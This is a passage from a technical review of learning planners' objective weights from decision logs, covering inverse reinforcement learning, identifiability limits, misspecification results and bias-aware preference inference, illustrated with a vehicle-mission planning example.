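An analyst can at least check whether the scale matters by repeating the fit with different units and conventions. If the fitted weight changes from 5/3 to 20/3, the log does not determine it, and the analyst should report the two planners' ranges separately. Researchers who trained an autopilot in the early 1990s similarly learned a separate model for each pilot, because their pilots flew the same flight plan in different ways. Separate models avoid an arbitrary compromise, but someone still has to decide which pilot's model the aircraft should use.

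### Learning from players of a missile-defence game

*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learned from people playing a naval defence training game and then outscored them. In the game, Strike Group Defender, players protect a ship from incoming missiles by launching decoys. The game has five types of decoy and ten types of missile, and a decoy that draws off one missile can steer another into the ship.

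The method, apprenticeship scheduling, learns what experts do next instead of why they do it. Whenever a player launches a decoy, the software compares that action with each available action the player passed over and records the differences. It uses these differences to train a classifier, here a decision tree, that predicts which of two actions an expert would prefer. In a new game, the program picks the action that wins the most comparisons, and a second classifier decides whether to take it or wait. Experts have to say which features matter, such as whether a decoy would lure a missile into the ship, but they don't have to explain how they weigh them.

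The data came from 311 games played by 35 staff and contractors at a federally funded research centre. Their experience ranged from general knowledge of the problem to professional training in it. Gombolay and colleagues selected the 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. They took one such game from each scenario, trained the program on 15 of them, and tested it on the scenario they had left out. Over all 16 scenarios, the program averaged 87,540 points and the human players averaged 74,728. The program beat the players' average in 12 scenarios.

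The result is weaker evidence for Bowman's theory than it seems. The program learned only from games in which the player stopped every missile, but it was compared with the average player, including those whose ships were hit. Learning only from successful games could explain much of its advantage, even if no errors were averaged out. A fairer test would compare the program with the 16 games it learned from. The statistical evidence is also somewhat weaker than reported. The p-value of 0.011 is the chance of winning more than 12 of 16 scenarios by luck, according to the formula in *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016), an earlier paper on the same experiment. The chance of winning 12 or more is 0.038, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

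Gombolay and colleagues needed the game's own scoring system to show that the program did better. Players gained 10,000 points for each missile they neutralised and lost 5,000 for each hit on the ship, plus 25 to 1,000 for each decoy, depending on its type. They also gained or lost a point or two for every second that a missile spent following a decoy or the ship. These numbers are themselves objective weights, which someone other than the players chose in advance. A player who saved expensive decoys for a later attack would score worse, even if a real captain would approve.

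A planning cell that learns weights from its own log has no independent score of this kind. If it uses the learned weights to compare the solver with the planners, a solver that finds the best plan under those weights always scores at least as well as they do. With a weight of 5/3, the solver's choice of D over E would count as an improvement on a planner who chose E.

A second experiment, in a simulated labour ward, measured whether nurses approved of the program's advice. The program learned from the pooled record of more than 3,000 decisions about beds and staff made by seven experienced nurses. Fifteen other nurses then played the simulation with its advice. They accepted 88% of the recommendations it ranked highest and rejected 88% of those it ranked lowest. This shows that the program had learned something nurses in general recognise as good practice, beyond the quirks of the seven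 who trained it. But nurses would also accept advice that reflected a habit they all shared. Some of the rejected advice was bad because the program had no information about which room contained heart-monitoring equipment, and the researchers learned of this gap only from the nurses.

Gombolay and colleagues also tested the method on simulated experts who made mistakes. When an expert picked a random task 20% of the time, 15 example schedules were enough for the program to identify both what to schedule and when to wait correctly at least 90% of the time. Random mistakes largely averaged out, as the theory predicts. The simulation did not include an expert who made the same mistake every time.

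The most promising use of the method for vehicle planning may be one where the learned habits do not affect the objective. In the missile-defence problem, Gombolay and colleagues used the learned policy to produce a first solution, then gave that solution to a conventional solver with an explicit objective. This let the solver discard inferior options sooner, so it found the optimal plan up to 9.5 times faster. If the experts' habits were bad, the solver would take longer but would still eventually find the best plan under the stated weights. The organisation has to supply those weights some other way, but it can use its planners' experience without treating it as a statement of values.

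### Matching a system to one person

Another response to disagreement is to give each person a system that decides as they would. DARPA's In the Moment programme pursued this for battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, explains that it sought to build systems with the attributes of people whom others trust, such as their tolerance of risk or their adherence to rules (the protocol focus described earlier). Trust here means willingness to hand over a difficult decision.

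McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report trials with 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

- Merit focus is how far a person gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far a person favours patients with closer ties to their own unit.
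- Personal safety is how far a person protects themselves when triage becomes dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far a person prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Participants first made decisions that revealed their attributes. They then saw decisions by several AI systems and rated how much they trusted each one. Some systems were adjusted to resemble the participant, some were adjusted to differ, and one was left unadjusted. Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions matched theirs more closely (the correlation was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several). When participants had to delegate to either a matched system or the unadjusted one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time.

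These results are compatible. A correlation of 0.22 means that similarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, so people's trust in a system depends mostly on other things. But a slight preference can settle a choice between two options. The 85% figure also comes only from a comparison with an unadjusted system. Participants might have preferred a system that followed the priorities of their commander or of a more experienced medic.

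There is a reasonable case for matching. Hu and colleagues note that triage often has no right answer, and if competent medics disagree, a system has to follow somebody's priorities. The medic who will answer for the outcome has a good claim to set them. A matched system is also easier to predict, which matters when there is no time to check its decisions, and it avoids compromise weights like those of the two planners, which could reflect only a choice of units. Some differences between medics come from skill rather than values. A medic who is especially quick at stopping bleeding may be right to stay with patients for whom a colleague could do little.

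In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unadjusted language model prioritises the thief. When the researchers instruct it to give weight to moral desert, it prioritises the other person, on the ground that they have more "moral merit". Many people would sympathise with that choice, but it makes the more seriously injured patient wait because of one person's view of who deserves care. Another medic's settings could reverse the order on the next shift. In war, the choice is also open to legal objection, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

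Copying the personal safety attribute would be a different sort of mistake. A medic who stays under cover may be sensibly protecting their own life. If an uncrewed vehicle can reach the casualty instead, most of the reason for caution disappears, but a system matched to the medic would still hold back.

The trust results do not show whether a system ought to have the matched attributes. Someone who favours their own unit will probably approve of a system that does the same, so the correlation would look the same even if that person, or their commander, thought on reflection that unit membership should not count. McVay and colleagues also found that attribute scores predicted how participants behaved in virtual-reality triage. This is good evidence that the attributes are stable, but it does not show whether they reflect intent or habit, since habits are also stable.

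Matching a solver to a planner's habits can also make mistakes harder to catch. A planner who habitually overlooks expected losses is the person least likely to object when the matched solver picks plan D. A colleague with different habits might notice at once, so an organisation that matches solvers to individuals would be wise to have someone else review the plans.

Planners can reasonably choose how many alternatives the mission planning software shows them, in what order, and how often it interrupts them, because these settings mainly affect their own work. But the weight on expected losses affects the crews who depend on the vehicles and the people waiting for rescue, so the commander should set it, and it should stay the same when the shift changes.

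## Why choices alone cannot separate intent from habit

Haste, attachment to the current plan, standing rules and personal quirks can all look like values in a plan log. Extra facts, such as which plan was current, often help tell them apart, but part of the difficulty remains however much is logged.

A planner's choice depends on what the planner wants and on how the planner chooses, which can be anything from careful comparison to taking the top item on a list. The log records only the resulting plan. Different combinations of objectives and ways of choosing can produce the same plan in every situation, so an analyst cannot tell from the log which combination is the real one. To settle on one, the analyst has to assume something about the objectives, the way of choosing, or both. The optimality assumption fixes the way of choosing in advance, which leaves only the weights to find.

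### Three explanations for choosing plan C

Suppose a planner picks plan C, the slow and safe one, on 100 missions in a row. Each time C was already the current plan, and a guideline recommended keeping expected losses below 2%. The planner may care a great deal about losses, with a weight of 7. Or the weight may be 2, and the planner leaves the current plan only for an improvement of more than 20 minutes. Or the weight may be 2, and the planner follows the guideline. All three explanations predict C every time, but they disagree about other kinds of mission:

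| Mission with plans A, B and C | Weight of 7 | Reluctance to change, w = 2 | 2% guideline, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the log | C | C | C |
| No current plan, guideline applies | C | B | C |
| C is current, guideline does not apply | C | C | B |

Suppose the planner chooses B on the second kind of mission and C on the third. Only reluctance to change plans explains both choices, but the planner may be reluctant either because changing a plan does real harm, equivalent to 20 minutes, or merely out of habit. Both kinds of planner would make the same choice on every possible mission. Yet a solver should keep C for the planner who sees real harm and switch to B for the habitual planner, who would gain 14 minutes by the intended score.

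The earlier suggestion to check whether planners change plans freely before anyone else has seen them is based on the assumption that real disruption depends on what other people have already started doing. This is sensible, but it comes from knowing how missions work, and nobody could have inferred it from the log.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. Their observer has much more than a plan log, namely perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. Call the person's behaviour π, the objective *R* and the way of choosing *p*, which turns an objective into behaviour. The observer knows π and looks for a pair that satisfies

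$$p(R) = \pi$$

According to the theorem, any behaviour π can result from any objective, given some way of choosing. The proof uses a way of choosing, *p*, that produces π whatever the objective is. A planner who picks C regardless of the objective could have a weight of 0, 2 or 1,000, or could even want to lose as many vehicles as possible.

Observing more situations narrows many of the ambiguities in inverse problems, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it does not necessarily narrow the ambiguity between intent and habit. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever a solver does, it falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some objective that the observations cannot rule out.

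Taken alone, the theorem is not very worrying. Far-fetched explanations fit any data set, and scientists usually discard them by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. The paper's main argument is that this does not work here. It measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. But some absurd explanations are barely longer than that:

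- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants only to perform exactly these actions, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly these actions, and always fails.

In any reasonable programming language, each of these adds only a few lines to the program for the behaviour. The reversal in the last one also works on the correct explanation. A planner who wants quick missions with few losses and is fairly good at planning them could make the same choices as one who wants slow missions with heavy losses and is equally bad at planning those. The second description only adds two minus signs to the first, so they are almost the same length.

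Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. This is the weaker part of the paper, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, it would not be clearly shorter than its reversal.

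Preferring simpler explanations, in the everyday sense of fewer parameters, can also mislead an analyst studying a plan log. A high weight on losses explains 100 choices of C with one number, while the other two explanations need a weight and either a penalty or a limit. An analyst with this preference will therefore choose the high weight, and will likewise mistake any habit that a changed weight can imitate for something the planners value.

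The observer therefore needs beliefs that do not come from observation, about what people probably want or what counts as roughly sensible choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People clearly share some of them, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. For example, the assumption that planners would rather lose fewer vehicles is enough to rule out the reversed objective, but it does not help to decide between a weight of 2 and a weight of 5/3.

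### How wrong the assumed way of choosing can be

The analyst has to assume some way in which planners choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when a nearly correct assumption gives nearly correct weights, supposing that the analyst has unlimited data.

The analyst's inference is reliable only if the optimality assumption holds exactly. If people choose in any other way, even one that produces behaviour the assumption allows, then for at least some true objectives the analyst will infer an objective whose best plans are wrong.

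A common alternative, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose at random but favour better plans. In the notation used for the suboptimality loss, the probability of choosing plan *x* is

$$P(x) \propto e^{-\beta F_w(x)}$$

where a higher β means more reliable choices. This model is more forgiving. It gives the right best plans as long as people choose the best action more often than any other in each situation.

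In the log of 100 missions, the planner took B 70 times and A, in haste, 30 times. With β set to 1, the fitted weight satisfies 6*w* − 10 = ln(70/30), so *w* is about 1.81 and the model correctly ranks B as the best of the three plans. If haste had led the planner to choose A 60 times and B 40 times, the weight would be about 1.60 and the model would wrongly rank A as the best, because it ranks the plan chosen more often higher, even when the choice is a habit.

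Even below that point, the weight may fail on new options. At 1.81, the solver still picks the riskier plan D over E, since E is better only when *w* is above 11/6. Skalse and Abate prove something similar for sequences of actions. If the effects of actions change, none of the standard models is guaranteed to identify the best plans, even if it describes exactly how people choose.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in a model's settings can allow a large error in the objective it infers. The paper measures the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0, when they rank all behaviour identically, to 1, when they rank it in opposite orders. One setting is the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, the standard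 models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred objective and the true one. Skalse and Abate had earlier expected small errors in settings like this to do little harm.

Even a small error in the discount factor γ can matter. Suppose the analyst assumes that γ is 0.9 when it is really 0.91. An objective could include a bonus of 90 for reaching some place and a penalty of 100 one step later. With γ at 0.9, the delayed penalty counts as 90 and cancels the bonus, so neither would affect behaviour and the analyst cannot rule them out. With γ at 0.91, the penalty counts as 91 and the two no longer cancel. The difference is only 1, but the bonus and penalty could be a million times larger, and the difference would then outweigh everything else in the objective.

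The 2024 paper also shows that if behaviour departs even slightly from what a noisy-choice model predicts, the error is not guaranteed to be below 1. This can happen when a person is almost indifferent between the options. Someone who picks one plan 50.1% of the time and another 49.9% behaves much like someone with the opposite preference, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Such a reversal may do little harm, because the person barely preferred one plan to the other.

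These are worst cases and do not show how large the error usually is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an empirical study in which wrong models of choosing led to large errors in the inferred objective, but better models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, but an analyst cannot assume that a nearly correct model of planners will yield nearly correct weights.

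### Predicting a planner and understanding one

Software can predict an expert's decisions very accurately without capturing what the expert would decide on reflection. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) distinguish tasks where the goal is to predict behaviour from tasks where the goal is to learn about a state of mind behind it, such as a preference or a considered judgement. They call the second kind inversion problems and argue that developers often treat them as prediction problems.

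Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of software that reads x-rays. Developers train it on radiologists' diagnoses and test whether it predicts their diagnoses of new x-rays. The software is meant to capture the radiologists' expertise, but tired radiologists do not always apply it. Research they cite suggests that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Software that predicted every diagnosis perfectly would repeat those errors. More x-rays would improve the predictions without correcting the errors, and developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working.

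A plan log could include the planner's hours on shift and the number of missions under way. Correcting for them would still require assuming that workload affects planners' judgement and not their aims. That assumption is easy to accept for x-rays, since a tumour matters as much at the end of a shift as at the start. It is less obvious for missions, because a minute may really be worth more on a day when other people are waiting for the same aircraft.

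Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that balancing several objectives does not solve an inversion problem. A solver can trade off minutes, fuel and losses precisely, but more precision does not help if the log does not show how much the planner would want each to count. They still think partial corrections are worthwhile. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down, and correcting for this improved search rankings without requiring a full understanding of users. An analyst could similarly correct for the order in which planning software lists its plans.

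### When the objectives are already known

Many of the strangest explanations arise because the theorems allow any objective. Mission planning usually has a short list of objectives, with a known better direction for each. If the score must be a weighted sum of minutes and expected losses, with no negative weights, it cannot reward losing vehicles or include a bonus that a later penalty cancels out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible objectives might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction does not exclude the true objective.

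Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, likewise thinks that inferring goals can work in narrow domains such as driving between two points, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks it probably would not work for running a company.

But people can still choose irrationally when the list of objectives is short. The three-plan example has only two objectives and one unknown weight, yet the analyst can get 5/3, 2 or 20/3 for that weight, depending on how they assume the planner chooses. Transport researchers face a similar problem when they estimate the value of an hour of travel time from people's choice of routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of that field, notes that the estimate is valid only if researchers fix the scale and the factors they leave out are unrelated to time and cost. Leaving out a planner's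 workload breaks the second condition if busy planners tend to choose the quickest plan.

The list may also be incomplete. The fit will then adjust other weights to account for what is missing, as it does when the model leaves out a rule. The review warns of the same problem with beliefs and constraints that a model omits.

### When good plans are all that matters

An organisation may not care why its planners chose as they did, as long as the solver produces good plans. Skalse and Abate agree that an objective inferred to imitate an expert does not have to be the expert's real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that training AI systems on people's preferences can produce useful behaviour even though the data only partly determine the objective. Imitation can also work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and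 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

This is a good answer when new missions resemble old ones and the organisation would be content with the plans its planners already make, but it is limited when conditions change. Rawat and Rust explain that economists try to recover preferences, instead of only summarising behaviour, partly to predict the effects of changes with no close precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so its records could not show directly what a much lower tax would do. Researchers estimated buyers' preferences and used them to simulate the lower tax. A planning cell that acquires faster aircraft is in a similar position. The explanations that agreed about C in the old log can then lead to different plans, and the solver has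 to follow one of them.

Organisations also buy solvers hoping to get better plans than people make. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to mimicry. To do better, software needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, so this model of error is "the main affair". Without it, an organisation cannot tell whether a solver's departure from its planners' habits is an improvement or comes from getting their intent wrong. Someone could judge the plans directly, but that judgement would be evidence from outside the log.

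AI alignment researchers face this problem on a larger scale. They want AI systems to act on what people want, and one proposal is to infer that from what people do. Christiano describes an easy version, with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, Christiano considered finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants a wide-open problem. Planning is easier because it has fewer objectives and the organisation can ask its planners and commanders what they meant. But learning weights only from the log leaves out their answers.

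### When intent forms in the choosing

The argument so far has assumed that the planner had an intended weight of 2 before making any choice. Research on decisions gives some reason to doubt this. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. If people had settled preferences, two logically equivalent questions should produce the same ranking of options, but they often produce different ones.

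*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that preferences can reverse even in moral judgements. Numerical information stood out more when people compared treatments side by side or adjusted one to match another, and qualitative information more when they chose between treatments or rated them. A planner's apparent concern for losses could similarly depend on whether the screen gives a percentage or describes what the crew would face.

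Choosing can also change what people like. In an experiment from *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, participants made a choice and then ranked new patterns. They tended to prefer patterns associated only with the chosen option and to like least those associated only with the rejected one. Ranking patterns is very different from planning missions, but a planner who approves quick plans for a year may come to value speed more, which would make the habit part of the planner's intent.

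When a new planner gradually moves from choosing A to choosing B, the choices alone don't show whether the planner is getting better at pursuing the same aims or acquiring different ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the first possibility, in which an observer infers a fixed objective from someone still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods and settings, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. An analyst who applied such a method to a plan log would have to assume that the planner's aims had stayed the same.

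If planners partly construct their intent as they choose, an analyst should not expect to recover one exact weight. But a planner's choice does not necessarily match their intent. The same planner could construct different preferences depending on whether a list starts with the quickest plan or the safest, and neither order is a better guide to intent. An analyst can still rule out many weights that the planner or commander would not endorse on reflection, even if this does not identify a single number.

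Suppose two equally careful ways of reflecting led a commander to weights of 1.5 and 3. Plan D is better at 1.5 and plan E is better at 3, so neither plan would be a mistake, and the software should show the commander both. A weight of 7, learned from a planner who stuck with plan C out of habit, would still be wrong.

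## Learning methods that allow for imperfect planners

A log of past choices cannot show how planners made them, so a method that doesn't assume they chose optimally has to assume something else. The analyst might assume that planners' mistakes are random, that the mistakes follow a known pattern, or, before looking at the log, that some weights are more plausible than others. Each assumption removes some habits from the learned weights but not all of them.

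### Treating mistakes as noise

The mildest approach allows only for noise in the record. Given many noisy records of one decision, Ahmadi and colleagues report the whole range of objectives that would make that decision optimal, instead of picking one. This discourages analysts from reading too much into a log, but it still assumes that the planner chose optimally.

Other researchers put the noise in the choice itself, usually with the Boltzmann model from the previous section. If a planner has only two plans, *x* and *y*, the probability of choosing *x* becomes

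$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(F_w(y)-F_w(x))}}$$

A higher β again means more reliable choices. At the intended weight of 2, plan B is two minutes better than plan A, so the planner picks B 88% of the time if β is 1 and 70% if β is 0.42.

Researchers often set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), measured it instead. They gave a person known goals to pursue, found the β that best explained the person's choices, and then used that β to infer goals the researchers did not know. In their simulations on small grids, they used 20 answers about known goals to estimate β and five more to infer the unknown goals.

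Measuring β helped with two of the three simulated systematic biases: short-sightedness and a tendency to judge a whole route by its best moment. It did not help with optimism or pessimism, in which the simulated person misjudged the chances of good outcomes. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a method that knew the exact bias. In a study of seven people, measuring β also improved what the software learned from routes they steered themselves with deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference when they only compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly.

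Optimism caused trouble partly because the noise model's best β changed with the person's goals, so a value measured on one set of goals did not apply to another. When the optimism was extreme, the model could not reproduce the behaviour under any goals. With extreme short-sightedness, the model fitted well and β was stable, but many different goals fitted about equally well, so a good fit did not identify the person's actual goals.

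An analyst who is unsure of β should guess low. At the intended weight, the probability of choosing A is at most e^(−2β), which is 14% when β is 1 but only 0.005% when β is 5. An analyst who assumes a nearly perfect planner will therefore rule out the intended weight after seeing the planner take a few shortcuts. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, setting β too low did much less damage than setting it too high.

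The noise model fails when errors tend to favour one side, because it assumes that a mistake in favour of speed is no more likely than an equally bad mistake in favour of safety. Suppose a planner is busy on 30% of missions and always takes the faster of two plans when busy. On 100 missions the planner chooses between A, the faster plan, and B, and picks B 70 times. On another 100 missions, A's expected loss is 8% instead of 10%, which makes A better than B by two minutes at the intended weight (56 against 58). The planner now picks A every time, out of haste when busy and on its merits otherwise.

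If the analyst measured β on the same missions with the weight known to be 2, the planner would pick the better plan 170 times out of 200, which gives a β of 0.87. Yet fitting the log with that β gives a weight of 1.78, and the solver again picks the riskier plan D over plan E. More missions of the same kind would not change this. Under the noise model, the second set should contain some errors in favour of B, but it contains none, so the fit gives losses a lower weight.

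Treating a bias as noise can be worse than learning nothing. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and measured how much probability an observer would assign to their true rewards. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. An observer using the noise model infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the big one. Mistakes like this could leave the observer further from the truth than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. In that case, a planning cell would do better to keep the weights it had set by hand.

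### Naming the bias in advance

If the analyst knows what kind of bias to expect, the software can estimate its strength along with the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Its simulated person walks through a small town to a restaurant, and values a meal *d* steps away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full worth. This person can set out for a vegetarian café but go into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who foresees the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

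The method considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, temptation and noise. If θ is one such combination and *a* is the observed route, then

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

An explanation is more probable if it was plausible beforehand and predicts the person's route well. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and once takes a detour to eat at a café. The method gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because avoiding temptation would explain the detour. A model without temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

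Evans and colleagues had no true preference to check this result against, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three trips. Of these people, 54% said the café, with a seven-point margin of error, which is hardly different from an even split. The 59% also depends on the starting assumptions, and rises if the analyst considers noise less likely. The example shows that the option a person chooses most often is not always the one they prefer, but it is weak evidence that the method finds the right preference.

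A planning cell could use a model of haste in which planners take the quickest acceptable plan when busy and the best plan otherwise. If the log of 100 missions shows which days were busy, the analyst can ignore the 30 hurried choices of A when estimating the weight. The 70 choices of B imply a weight between 5/3 and 20/3, a wide range that includes the intended 2. If the log does not show which days were busy, the analyst must estimate both the haste and the weight from the same choices, and a low weight with no haste also fits them well. The attention-aware method described earlier is also a named-bias model, with gaps in attention as the bias.

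A bias can make choices more informative when the analyst knows it precisely. Suppose a planner switches from the current plan C to plan B. If the planner has no attachment to C, the switch implies that the weight is at most 20/3. If the analyst knows that the planner changes plans only for an improvement of at least ten minutes, the same switch implies that the weight is at most 10/3.

Chan, Critch and Dragan found this effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of rewards. A driver who looked seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which set was the true one. A driver who looked only three steps ahead drove in two distinct ways, and an observer who knew the driver was short-sighted could rule out about half of the sets. This benefit requires an accurate model of the bias. If the planner who left C had no attachment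 to it, the limit of 10/3 would be wrong, and the real weight could be 5.

A rougher model can still be useful. In many of their tests, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than the noise model, and so did a model that mixed up two forms of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and a steep discount on later rewards. These tests were all simulations, mostly of very small decision problems. For planners, the results suggest that a penalty for changing plans is worth including even if the analyst can only guess its size. But a named-bias model can only remove habits that someone has thought to include, and any others may still affect the weights or be counted as the wrong bias.

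### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when the analyst assumes the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a model that allows only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

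They therefore tried to learn the bias itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a person's moves. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks:

- The algorithm with known rewards trains the network on 7,000 tasks in which the analyst knows what the person wants. It then looks for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks.
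- The algorithm without known rewards assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids. Five types each had a bias: giving in to temptation, going out of their way to avoid it, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. A sixth type had no bias, and each of the six also had a noisy version. The researchers planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or noisy planner, without letting it adapt to the person.

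| Assumption about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisy | 79.7% |
| Learned, with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, without known rewards | 86.4% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was a poor substitute for an exact planner. For the unbiased person, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the algorithm with known rewards. The exact planner also did better for all five biased people when they were not noisy, even though it wrongly assumed that they had no bias. But it did very badly with some of the noisy ones, earning less than 10% for two.

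Results on these tasks may understate how harmful a bias can be. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality worked well whenever the person eventually reached the best square, because knowing where that square is was nearly enough to earn the full reward. A planner's choice between speed and safety doesn't reveal the right weight in the same way.

The algorithm without known rewards also depended heavily on its starting point. When the researchers left out the initial training on an optimal planner, its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting the unbiased person's moves on new grids, getting 72% right compared with 64% with the training. Choosing a version by its predictions alone would therefore have meant choosing one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless.

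A planning cell could obtain known rewards by running exercises in which planners work to stated weights. This could reveal habits nobody had thought to name, if planners behave in exercises as they do on missions. An exercise without time pressure would miss the effects of haste. The algorithm that doesn't need known rewards would probably leave those effects in the weights. In the log of 100 missions, a weight of 5/3 already makes every choice optimal, so a method that starts by assuming near-optimal choices would have little basis for inferring a bias.

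Later researchers mostly moved away from learning the whole bias with a network. Chan, Critch and Dragan used exact calculations to measure how much a correct model of the bias could help, and found a large benefit that the network's poor planning had hidden. Ghosal and colleagues still used tasks with known goals, but to measure a single number, β.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, object that people cannot interpret a bias stored in a network. They accept that inferring anything useful from choices requires some assumptions, but argue that perfect optimality need not be one of them. Their method lets the analyst fix some parts of the decision model and infer the rest in understandable terms, such as how flexible a clinician's decisions are or how optimistic their beliefs are. A planning cell could fix the weights at the values its commander has set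 and infer how its planners depart from them. The resulting description of the planners' habits would be useful for training.

### Starting from prior weights

An analyst who cannot describe the planners' habits may still have a rough idea of sensible weights. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, combine this with the record of what people did. In the notation used here, their method minimises

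$$\alpha\,\lVert w-\hat{w}\rVert^2 + L(w)$$

where *ŵ* is the analyst's prior weights, *L* is the average suboptimality loss, and α sets how much the prior counts. When α is zero, only the observed choices matter. As α grows, the result approaches the prior.

The prior should come from outside the log of planners' past choices, for example from market prices or physical limits. A prior fitted to those choices would reproduce the planners' habits and could not correct them.

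Their main example is a simulated shop that can stock up to 15 units. The manager behaves as if storage were far more expensive than it is, and so keeps too little stock. The researchers set α to 0.1 and gave the method a prior that was wrong about every cost, but less wrong about storage than the manager was.

| | Cost to order a unit | Cost to hold a unit | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
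| Values that explain the manager's orders | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The resulting orders were optimal except at the highest stock levels, where the method ordered one or two units. These orders were much better than the manager's, but mostly because of the prior. The learned holding cost, which the manager got most wrong, was slightly further from the true value than the prior was. In another test, Junca and Leiva used an optimal manager and found that the learned costs became less accurate as they made the prior worse.

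For the log of 100 missions, the learned weight depends heavily on α. Each of the 30 choices of A adds a loss of 6*w* − 10 when *w* is between 5/3 and 20/3, so the average loss is 1.8*w* − 3. With a prior of *ŵ*, the best weight in that range is *ŵ* − 0.9/α, or 5/3 if that is higher. Even if the prior is exactly right at 2, the method returns 5/3 when α is 1, 1.7 when α is 3 and 1.9 when α is 9. The solver picks E over D only if α is above 5.4. An analyst who added up the losses instead of averaging them would need an α 100 times as large, and would have to raise it as the log grew.

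The right α can't be determined from the log, and Junca and Leiva say that how to choose it is an open question. This method pulls the weights towards the prior whatever the reason planners' choices differ from it, so it can reduce the effect of any habit, including one nobody has noticed. It will also reduce the influence of planners who depart from an outdated prior because they know better.

### Looking for weights that beat the planner

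The methods above all try to explain what the planner did. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, the 2026 paper by Kitaoka that coined "compromise weights", instead looks for weights whose best plan is at least as good as the planner's on every objective. It assumes that a planner would never object to a plan both faster and safer than their own.

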